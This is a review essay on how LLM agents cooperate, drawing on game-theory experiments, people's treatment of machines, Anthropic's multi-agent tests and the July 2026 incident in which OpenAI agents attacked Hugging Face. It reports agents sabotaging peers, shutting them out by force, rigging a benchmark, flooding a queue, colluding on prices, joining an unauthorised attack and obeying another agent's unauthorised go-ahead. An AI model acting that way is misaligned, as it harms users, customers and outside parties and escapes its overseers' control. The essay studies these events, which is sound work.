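The models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 coordinate much better. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents plan physical tasks as a team, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had models write programs that play cooperative games with partners from separate runs. In one version of the card game Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 points with such partners, while the best earlier method averaged 4.8. Both players receive the same reward in these games, so the results show that newer models are more skilled at cooperating but not whether they are more willing to cooperate.

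Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of willingness in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing each function at no more than eight points. All five had the same functions but were not told so. Pooling their results would have given them up to 40 points per function. The prompt mentioned a message board but not other agents, and it contained no request to share. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.

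GPT-6 Astra's agents posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon's about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol's about 28. All three models scored higher with the board than without it. Argon's score rose the most, from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. In one run, its agents divided up the testing before they had used up their allowance. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per run, mostly final summaries from agents that had already solved the problem alone.

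In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, models that did better alone tended to post more, whereas in Yadav and colleagues' experiment ability and group performance were almost unrelated. But the agents' tasks were different. Eichhorn and colleagues' agents could benefit from sharing, because others might post useful data in return. When they could test 32 points per function, some decided that they had enough data and posted nothing. Agents that share mainly when they want something back are trading, and trade can be very productive without generosity.

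Other agents may fail to share or use information because they do not look for it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two of four agents complementary halves of a calculation. Each agent could save its work in a storage space, but the prompt did not mention that all four used the same one. When the prompt included an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's saved result in each of the 50 runs. Without that instruction, this happened in only one run of 50. The agents had looked once, found the storage empty and never checked again, which someone who saw only these runs might have mistaken for unwillingness to cooperate.

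### No motive to harm, but no urge to help

Removing rivalry takes away a motive to harm others but doesn't make agents inclined to help. Yadav and colleagues' agents could easily do harm by altering a piece of information before sending it, and only the recipient would be penalised. None of the study's five measures counts altered pieces separately from unanswered requests, so we can learn little about deliberate harm from the results. In its quoted notes, o3 wrote about getting something in return for information, not about making others fail.

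There is better evidence that a disposition to help is often missing. In another version of their experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board and left a note in a shared folder, supposedly from another agent, asking for data. Of 150 agents running GPT-6 Luna, 149 found the note and none replied. Some Claude Fable 5.1 agents thought the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, and other agents reasoned that sharing would not improve their own score. Caution about an unexplained note is reasonable, but one would expect the concern for their own score from agents that are indifferent to others.

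Unprompted help is uncommon even when the need is obvious. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), agents worked on a coding task while another agent posted messages about struggling with a difficult proof. Of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help most often, in 29% of sessions. Across the study's settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for other agents when helping took less away from its own work.

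Because agents are sensitive to how much they give up by helping, their good conduct might not survive a shortage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested agents that had separate tasks and no shared reward. They did favours for each other in 86% of tasks when the helper had 15 turns, 43% when it had eight and none when it had four. When the prompt told them to help, they did so in 87% of tasks even with four turns.

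## How language models and people play the same cooperation games

People learn when to expect betrayal mostly by dealing with other people. This experience will help them predict AI agents only if the agents respond to similar situations much as people do, for instance by cooperating about as often and by stopping cooperation with an uncooperative partner at about the same point. Researchers can check this by having language models play games that economists have long used to study people.

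### How often models cooperate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and found that their average cooperation rates varied widely. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People who play the game once cooperate about 37% of the time, which is near the middle of the models' range but would poorly predict the behaviour of either of these two models.

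A new version of a model can also behave quite differently from the old one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Someone who had learned how far to trust one of these models would have had to relearn that after an upgrade.

The last round is especially revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Typically, between 10% and 20% of people still cooperate then, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. A person who played like that would seem to have built up trust in order to exploit it. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may not apply the reasoning that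 favours defecting at the end.

Models can also start a game like people and then diverge from them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in several classic experiments and compared eleven of them with people in a public goods game. Eight contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people by the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order.

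A model might match people at the start because it has read about the human experiments. Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar human response was no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting an offer, so a responder who wanted the most points should have rejected anything lower. The only model trained for reasoning was also the only one to set the correct cutoff.

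Small models can also miss cues that people respond to. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small models with human data. People cooperated only 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing, which makes it hard to reward or punish anyone. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

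Some of the variation may depend on how much a model deliberates. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game in a group of four. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back 50 of its own 100 points, and each of the other three gains 50. If everyone contributes, each finishes with 200 points, but a player who keeps its points while the others contribute finishes with 250.

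GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without written reasoning. The rate fell by about 60% when it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, and to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58%.

The content of the reasoning probably mattered as well as its length. In one five-step trial, the model's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest. Keeping the points is the correct way to maximise self-interest in a single round. If the goal were to maximise the group's total, a model could reason for just as long and always contribute.

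Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated.

| Ordinary model / reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: ordinary | Public goods: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
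| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair. It also gave less in the dictator game, where a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. But reasoning changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour very little in the two games in the table, so it does not necessarily make a model selfish. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

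Three other games measured whether the models would sacrifice points to punish unfairness. After seeing one player take points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials, and o1 did so in 59. Results for the other pairs were mixed. With reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models less often punished a partner who had let them down, but they were slightly more likely to punish on someone else's behalf.

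Reasoning agents also lowered the earnings of the groups they joined. Li and Shirado had groups of four agents, with different mixes of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game. Full cooperation would have added 4,000 points to a group's starting money. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, while all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but the group's total earnings fell with each o1 agent added.

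When GPT-4o and o1 played together, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. In preliminary tests, o1 cooperated somewhat more when players started with more points. This fits the idea that abundance makes agents more cooperative, though people in Leibbrandt and Lynham's experiment became greedier when the shared pool was larger.

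### The human finding behind the comparison

Li and Shirado's title comes from a 2012 paper in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people's first impulse is often to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. They suggested that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, and carry the habit into one-off games where it does not. In their experiments, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

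The effect of time pressure on contributions largely disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 people. Each participant received $4 or a similar amount in local currency and decided how much to put into a fund that doubled the money and split it among four people. Those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, the group under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

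The original analysis left out anyone who missed the time limit. In the replication, 66% of people under time pressure answered too late, but only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left these people out, the hurried group appeared to contribute 10 points more.

This can happen even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40%, whatever the deadline. The hurried and unhurried groups in the experiment then both give 50% on average. If the researchers remove slow people only from the hurried group, its average rises to 60%, which looks like an effect of hurrying.

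*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, 2020), a later meta-analysis, also found no compelling evidence that intuition makes people cooperative. The question is not completely settled, because *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an effect of time pressure in an experiment designed to prevent late answers.

Li and Shirado's models reproduce a human pattern that is weak at most and may not exist. GPT-4o's contributions fell by 63 percentage points with 15 reasoning steps, compared with 8.6 points in the original human data. Li and Shirado suggest that models may behave this way because developers build them from human intelligence and for human users, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

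The models in that study also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer reasoning models respond strongly to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. Reasoning models distinguished between the two kinds of partner more sharply than non-reasoning models. This pattern resembles the reciprocity that evolution may have favoured in people and is hard to describe as simple selfishness.

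### Similar averages, different individuals

A group of agents can match human averages even if its members don't behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues had language models repeat a large experiment originally run with people. In one version, 625 players on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, usually four. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors also got nothing. The prompts used "green" and "brown" for the choices so the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

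The nine models tested cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the rest of the analysis because its average was closest to the human one, so the similarity is partly due to that choice. On the grid, Llama 4 agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Both groups also cooperated about as much on the grid as in a less regular network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

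On the grid, cooperation rates varied much more among people than among agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. On the less regular network, they varied almost as much among agents as among people, perhaps because the agents' situations differed more there.

The agents also followed different rules from people. People's choices depended on their own last move and on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. Llama 4's agents also responded to their neighbours, but often more sharply. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made the group's behaviour fluctuate more like a human group's, but the remaining agents still followed different rules from people.

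These differences matter to anyone deciding whom to trust. Suppose two groups both cooperate 40% of the time. In one, 40% of the members always cooperate and the rest never do, so it helps to find out who is reliable. In the other, every member cooperates 40% of the time, so there is no reliable partner to find. Among AI agents, knowing which model a partner runs on may be more useful than getting to know that particular agent.

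### Adjusting to risk

People expect a sensible partner to contribute more when more is at stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests this with a game for six players, who each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account ends up with less than 120 units, the players may lose everything they have kept. If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, they all keep the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player ends up with an average of 4 units when the risk of loss is 90%, and 36 when it is 10%. Players who care about average winnings should therefore try to reach the target only when the risk is above 50%.

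Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. Most of the language models treated the two risks alike. In groups of six copies, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Extreme caution might explain that, but it can't explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. Grok 4.20 gave up 37 of its 40 units in that case. These payments helped nobody, so concern for the group can't explain them either.

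This seems to be partly because the prompt did not state each player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. But both still paid an equal share when the risk was only 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

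When the researchers asked them separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but their payments in the game hardly changed. What an agent says it should do may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour.

### Adjusting to partners

The models responded to their partners, but not as a selfish player would. When five scripted partners never paid anything, the group couldn't reach the target and every payment was wasted, yet every model paid something. Some early payments are reasonable, since a model can't yet know how its partners will behave. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid another 12 and 11 units on average after the group could no longer succeed, while the other three models paid almost nothing from that point on.

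Qwen3-235B also contributed about 30 units in total when its partners gave nothing, but only 20 when they always gave the maximum. A person wary of freeloaders would probably do the reverse.

In mixed groups, someone could easily mistake a model's habit for betrayal. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a single Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups did. If a group needed one more round of equal payments, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in that round 92% of the time. Its partners had relied on its payments for nine rounds and could no longer make up the difference.

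But Qwen3-235B skipped the last payment just as often when the group did not need it. Groups made up only of Qwen3-235B almost always failed because agents skipped that payment, though making it would have guaranteed each agent about 20 units. The model seems to have responded to the round number, not to an opportunity to exploit anyone. A person who infers greed or malice from this pattern would probably misjudge how the agent would behave in a different game.

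Such a habit could still spread, because the player who contributes least in any group keeps the most, even if the whole group does badly. The researchers calculated which model would become most common if agents tended to copy others that earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays together, Qwen3-235B became the most common. With a 90% risk of loss, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread instead at moderate and high risk. As in West and colleagues' experiment with people, competing against a wider set of players favoured cooperation.

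### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Instructions can make agents either competitive or cooperative in the same game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent received capacity in proportion to its bid and paid its full bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, selfish bidding leads both to bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity and a profit of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but makes a profit of 0.9.

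Agents that had to maximise their profit in the current round settled on the selfish bids. Other agents had ten rounds and a prompt that explained how both could save money. It advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. These agents lowered their bids together, which shows that they could carry out a cooperative strategy but does not show whether they would have chosen one without that advice.

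The other game was a *Cournot market*, in which competitors choose quantities and the total affects the price. Two agents began at the selfish level of 5 units each. One dropped to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75, which maximizes their joint profit. When the researchers made one agent jump to 5.625, the other retaliated by moving to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its partner cut back. It also raised its quantity in the last two rounds, much as people often stop cooperating when they know a game is about to end.

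Whether an agent's cooperation is welcome depends on who is outside the group. If the agents are sellers, their cooperation harms buyers. Suppose production is free and the price is 15 minus the total quantity. When the sellers cut their total from 10 units to 7.5, the price rises from 5 to 7.5. Their joint profit goes up by 6.25, but buyers lose about 21.9 because they pay more and buy less. The vending-machine study counted attempts to fix prices as misconduct, although they are also attempts by competitors to cooperate.

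### How people treat machines

Many people cooperate less with machines than with other people, even when they expect the machine to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports this pattern from nine experiments. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares the American results with those of 600 new participants in Japan.

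Their trust game worked like Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. The safe option gave each player 30 points. If the first player trusted the second instead, the second player chose between 70 points for each of them and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Other participants played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers set the AI's chance of cooperating to match how often people had cooperated with each other. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

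| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Fear of betrayal can't explain the American second players' behaviour, because they already knew that the AI had trusted them and nothing it did afterwards could hurt them. Americans in the first player's role trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78% and 74%).

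Guilt may explain some of the difference between the countries. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. Even if guilt evolved to repair useful relationships, as Trivers argued, culture may influence whether people feel it towards a machine.

People in Japan may still treat machines and humans differently. The gap of 10 percentage points in the Japanese trust game could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a weaker version of the American pattern. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used, so people may behave differently now.

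Whether people exploit a machine can depend on whether they play with it more than once. In a Spanish laboratory experiment, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in how people treated human and artificial partners in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In repeated games, people cooperated less with the artificial agent. They were also more likely to defect against it when they expected it to cooperate, even though it was acting on behalf of another person, who would bear the loss.

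Making an agent more generous may not solve this problem. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round, after exchanging messages. Some partners were people, and others were language-model agents told to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents balanced their own interests against the common good, giving slightly more weight to their own.

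People cooperated as much with the fair agents as with human partners, and less with the other agents. The cooperative agents kept every promise, yet people broke more promises to them than to the fair agents, which sometimes broke their own. The agents also differed in how they talked and reasoned, so this does not show that an agent should break promises to earn respect. Participants who played with fair agents expected more of the other participants to cooperate, and that expectation was the best predictor of whether they cooperated themselves.

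People can also cooperate readily with a current chatbot when they have time to build a relationship. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 and play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against it with no fixed last round. They found high cooperation.

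## Agents observed in shared computer systems and markets

An agent working on a shared computer has many more options than the two in the prisoner's dilemma, and it has no table of payoffs. It can look for others using the system, give way to them, damage their work or ask a human what to do. In tests published in August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude models this kind of freedom in settings where they had to share a program, a limited queue or a market.

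### Three agents and one program

Anthropic modelled its main test on behaviour it had seen in agents doing real work. It started three copies of a Claude model on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and told each copy to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours.

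Only one version of the program could end up in use, so an agent could succeed only if the other two failed. The instructions alone created this rivalry. Goals can create rivalry even when nothing else is scarce.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Other agents were undoing their work, but only because they were following their own orders.

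Anthropic ran the test, which involved three agents, 120 times per model. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when two agents gave up, and some when all three agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

Some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview ended in a truce after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. An observer who stopped watching before the reversal would have recorded a conquest. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to get things done is separate from its willingness to get along with others, since the more capable models could also use force sooner.

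Truces often began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly. A Mythos Preview agent thought about shutting out the other two, but worried that this could harm "real colleagues" and that an endless fight would make the program unusable.

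In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others gave up the program, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions.

Self-interest can explain why agents would agree to such a contest. If three evenly matched agents fight, and the fighting has a 40% chance of ruining the program, each has a 20% chance of success, compared with 33% in a fair contest. But self-interest doesn't explain why the losers kept the agreement. Nothing forced them to concede, and conceding left them no chance of success, while resuming the fight might have let them win. They may have treated the agreement as binding or decided that their users would not want the fight to continue.

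The test shows that agents without evolved instincts can turn on each other quickly when their orders conflict. It does not refute the narrower claim that agents have little reason to defect when they would gain nothing, because each agent here had something to gain. The agents' suspicion is harder to explain by the payoffs, because an agent that finds its work has been undone could start by asking why.

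Anthropic does not report a version in which the three orders were compatible, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage came from the conflict between them. The closest comparison is Khatua and colleagues' experiment, in which pairs of coding agents with compatible tasks often failed because they ignored each other's plans or broke promises. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic's agents also faced copies of themselves, and a model that settles a conflict with its copies might not do so with another company's agent.

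Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. In another test, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, made conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both groups completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high completion rate while sharing a lot of work.

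### A crowded queue

Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue, sending about 20,000 requests for every job accepted in one run. They caused harm without hostility, since they were trying to get their own jobs through and sending more requests was an obvious way to do it.

Every agent would have a reason to do this. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second, its share rises to 77%. But if all ten do the same, each is back to 10%, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If handling requests uses up some of the system's capacity, every agent ends up with less than before.

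This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although an agent could be in one without knowing it had rivals. The problem is worse when the agents are similar, because copies of one model are likely to all think of asking constantly, while only a few people in a varied crowd might. Anthropic expects sudden shortages wherever many agents make the same decisions about a resource. It suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but notes that the result would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

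### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Anthropic's agents cooperated readily in a market known as a *Bertrand game*, in which three to eight of them sold the same product. The product cost each agent 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is barely above 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

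Suppose three sellers agree to charge 15 and share 90 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 150 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.90 gets all 90 customers and makes 441 that round, but if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it makes almost nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the seller gives profit in the next round at least about two-thirds as much weight as profit in the current one. With eight sellers, each has a smaller share, so the required weight rises to about 0.87. At a price of 15, the 90 customers together pay 450 more per round than they would at cost.

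The agents also matched each other's prices to the penny when they could see only a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it unless they stay well above cost, since honest competitors with the same costs should also end up charging the same.

Similarity between agents does not always make cooperation more likely. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Hofstadter's superrational players, by contrast, would cooperate because they know that they will all make the same choice.

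### Agents that risked their own results

Agents from another company, OpenAI, behaved very differently during an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents helped one another even though their tests were scored separately, and that some risked failing their own tests to do so. The three researchers did the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

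Some of the difference from Anthropic's conflict test arises because one OpenAI agent could pass without making another fail, and agents could share what they learned without losing it. Game theory would predict less fighting under those conditions, but it would not predict that an agent interested only in its own score would risk that score.

Many of the agents recruited for risky experiments had little to lose by helping. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra explains that these agents typically had only a small computing budget left, and that many also believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then decided that its own prospects were probably "already near zero".

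An agent that still cared about its result could be more cautious. One agent had first suggested a kind of risky experiment and prepared to run an ambitious version itself, but then backed out. It estimated that the risk to its own result was perhaps more than 20% and that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful.

The agents had nothing to lose by helping, but that does not explain why they helped. None of the GPT-6 Luna agents that found Eichhorn and colleagues' request for data replied to it.

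The blog post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* explains the sacrifices by self-interest. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% chance of passing, and if one gives up its own attempt to gather information for the others, each of their chances rises to 40%. If the agents draw lots to decide who makes the sacrifice, then before the draw each has a 36% chance of passing, so even selfish agents would agree to it. But the agent that lost the draw would do better to back out, and these agents had no way to enforce a deal. The author later accepted that many common training methods would not produce agents that keep such commitments, and called the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

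The agents' written reasoning suggests mixed motives. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The reasons included helping other agents or returning favours in 21 cases, and an assignment from another agent in 25. Nearly all the agents also hoped to learn something that would help with the tests. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The figures also cover only reasons for joining the attack, which is different from risking one's own result.

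Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades. They also did not notice agents free-riding, for instance by working only on their own tests while urging others to do work that benefited everyone.

When the agents had to share limited resources, they sometimes took turns and sometimes got in each other's way. One agent wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding, so it announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes one agent's complaint that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

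### Training on group reward

The agents may have made the sacrifices because OpenAI trained them on *group reward*, which rewards each agent for the result of the whole group. Suppose five agents each answer a question, and each receives a reward equal to the total number of correct answers. If three are right, all five receive 3, including the two that were wrong.

Now suppose the questions are so hard that each agent has only a 20% chance of answering correctly. On average, the group gets one right. If one agent abandons its own question to test an idea, and this raises the other four agents' chances to 50% each, the group gets two right on average. The agent that gave up its question then receives an average reward of 2 instead of 1. If it had been rewarded only for its own answer, its average reward would have fallen from 0.2 to zero.

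Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings more reward, so if agents are rewarded as a group, it would strengthen this kind of sacrifice. This resembles kin selection, with shared reward in place of shared genes. The agents might then keep the habit in a test that scores them separately, much as people tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

Agents trained on group reward should help each other most when tests are hard and one agent's discovery is useful to many. On easier tests, sacrificing an answer to help the others can backfire. If each of the five agents had a 90% chance of answering correctly, the group would average 4.5 correct answers. If one agent sacrificed its answer, the group could get at most four, which would reduce everyone's reward.

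The July incident fits this prediction. OpenAI reports that 22% of the tests had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tests that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. But this evidence can't distinguish between explanations, because agents with those tests also had the least to lose and the most reason to ask for help.

The agent that backed out is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. A 5% chance of a discovery that let ten other agents pass would give the group an expected gain of 0.5 passes, more than the expected loss of 0.2 passes from a 20% risk of losing one. An agent that expected that much benefit and cared only about the total number of passes should have gone ahead. This agent may have expected much less, or it may have given extra weight to its own result.

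Group reward also does not reliably teach agents to help. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a simple game in which agents earn individual rewards for unlocking their own doors and a larger collective reward if everyone's door is unlocked. An agent may benefit from another's action without seeing it, as a driver does when a neighbour leaves a parking space free. During training, it is then hard to trace the reward to the action that earned it.

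AI companies have good reasons to train agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that they will increasingly do this instead of using prompts to assign each agent a role. It cites a research system in which several Claude agents did 90.2% better than one agent on an internal Anthropic test, though the group processed 3.75 times as much text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted that existing methods for fine-tuning language models relied on individual rewards, and developed a method that treats collaboration as a problem for the agents to solve together.

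OpenAI has used group reward with other kinds of AI. Its agents for the video game *Dota 2* had a setting called "team spirit", which ranged from 0, where an agent's reward depended only on its own performance, to 1, where it depended on the team's average.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company trains its most advanced language models to delegate parts of a task to additional agents they start, called *subagents*, and to exchange information with them. OpenAI believes some agents carried this habit into training tasks they were supposed to do alone, and that further training reinforced it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kinds became much more common.

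This is evidence that training contributed to the collaboration, but it does not confirm the theory about group reward. OpenAI says that collaborating was beneficial in this training, but does not say how it divided the reward. A subagent may have no score of its own to give up, so learning to work for another agent is different from learning to sacrifice one's own result.

### Obedience and pressure

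Training with subagents could have taught the agents to obey other agents. If a subagent earns reward when the agent in charge succeeds, it may earn that reward by following instructions without understanding how its work helps. Agents that learned to do this would take risks when another agent told them to, whether or not the group benefited.

OpenAI describes an agent that recognised its next step would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued.

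Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes its subagent training made agents more inclined to defer to each other. OpenAI claims less in its own accounts, which link the training to unauthorised collaboration and treat the agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals as a separate problem.

Some agents volunteered, which obedience doesn't explain. Some of the earliest risky experiments began after one agent suggested them, though nobody had assigned the work. At least one agent wrote that it would never see the result and that taking part would be altruistic.

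The agents may also have been too agreeable. Developers train models to help users, which might also make them accommodating towards other agents. A model might refuse a single request but give in when the requests became more urgent or came from more agents, even if none of them had any authority.

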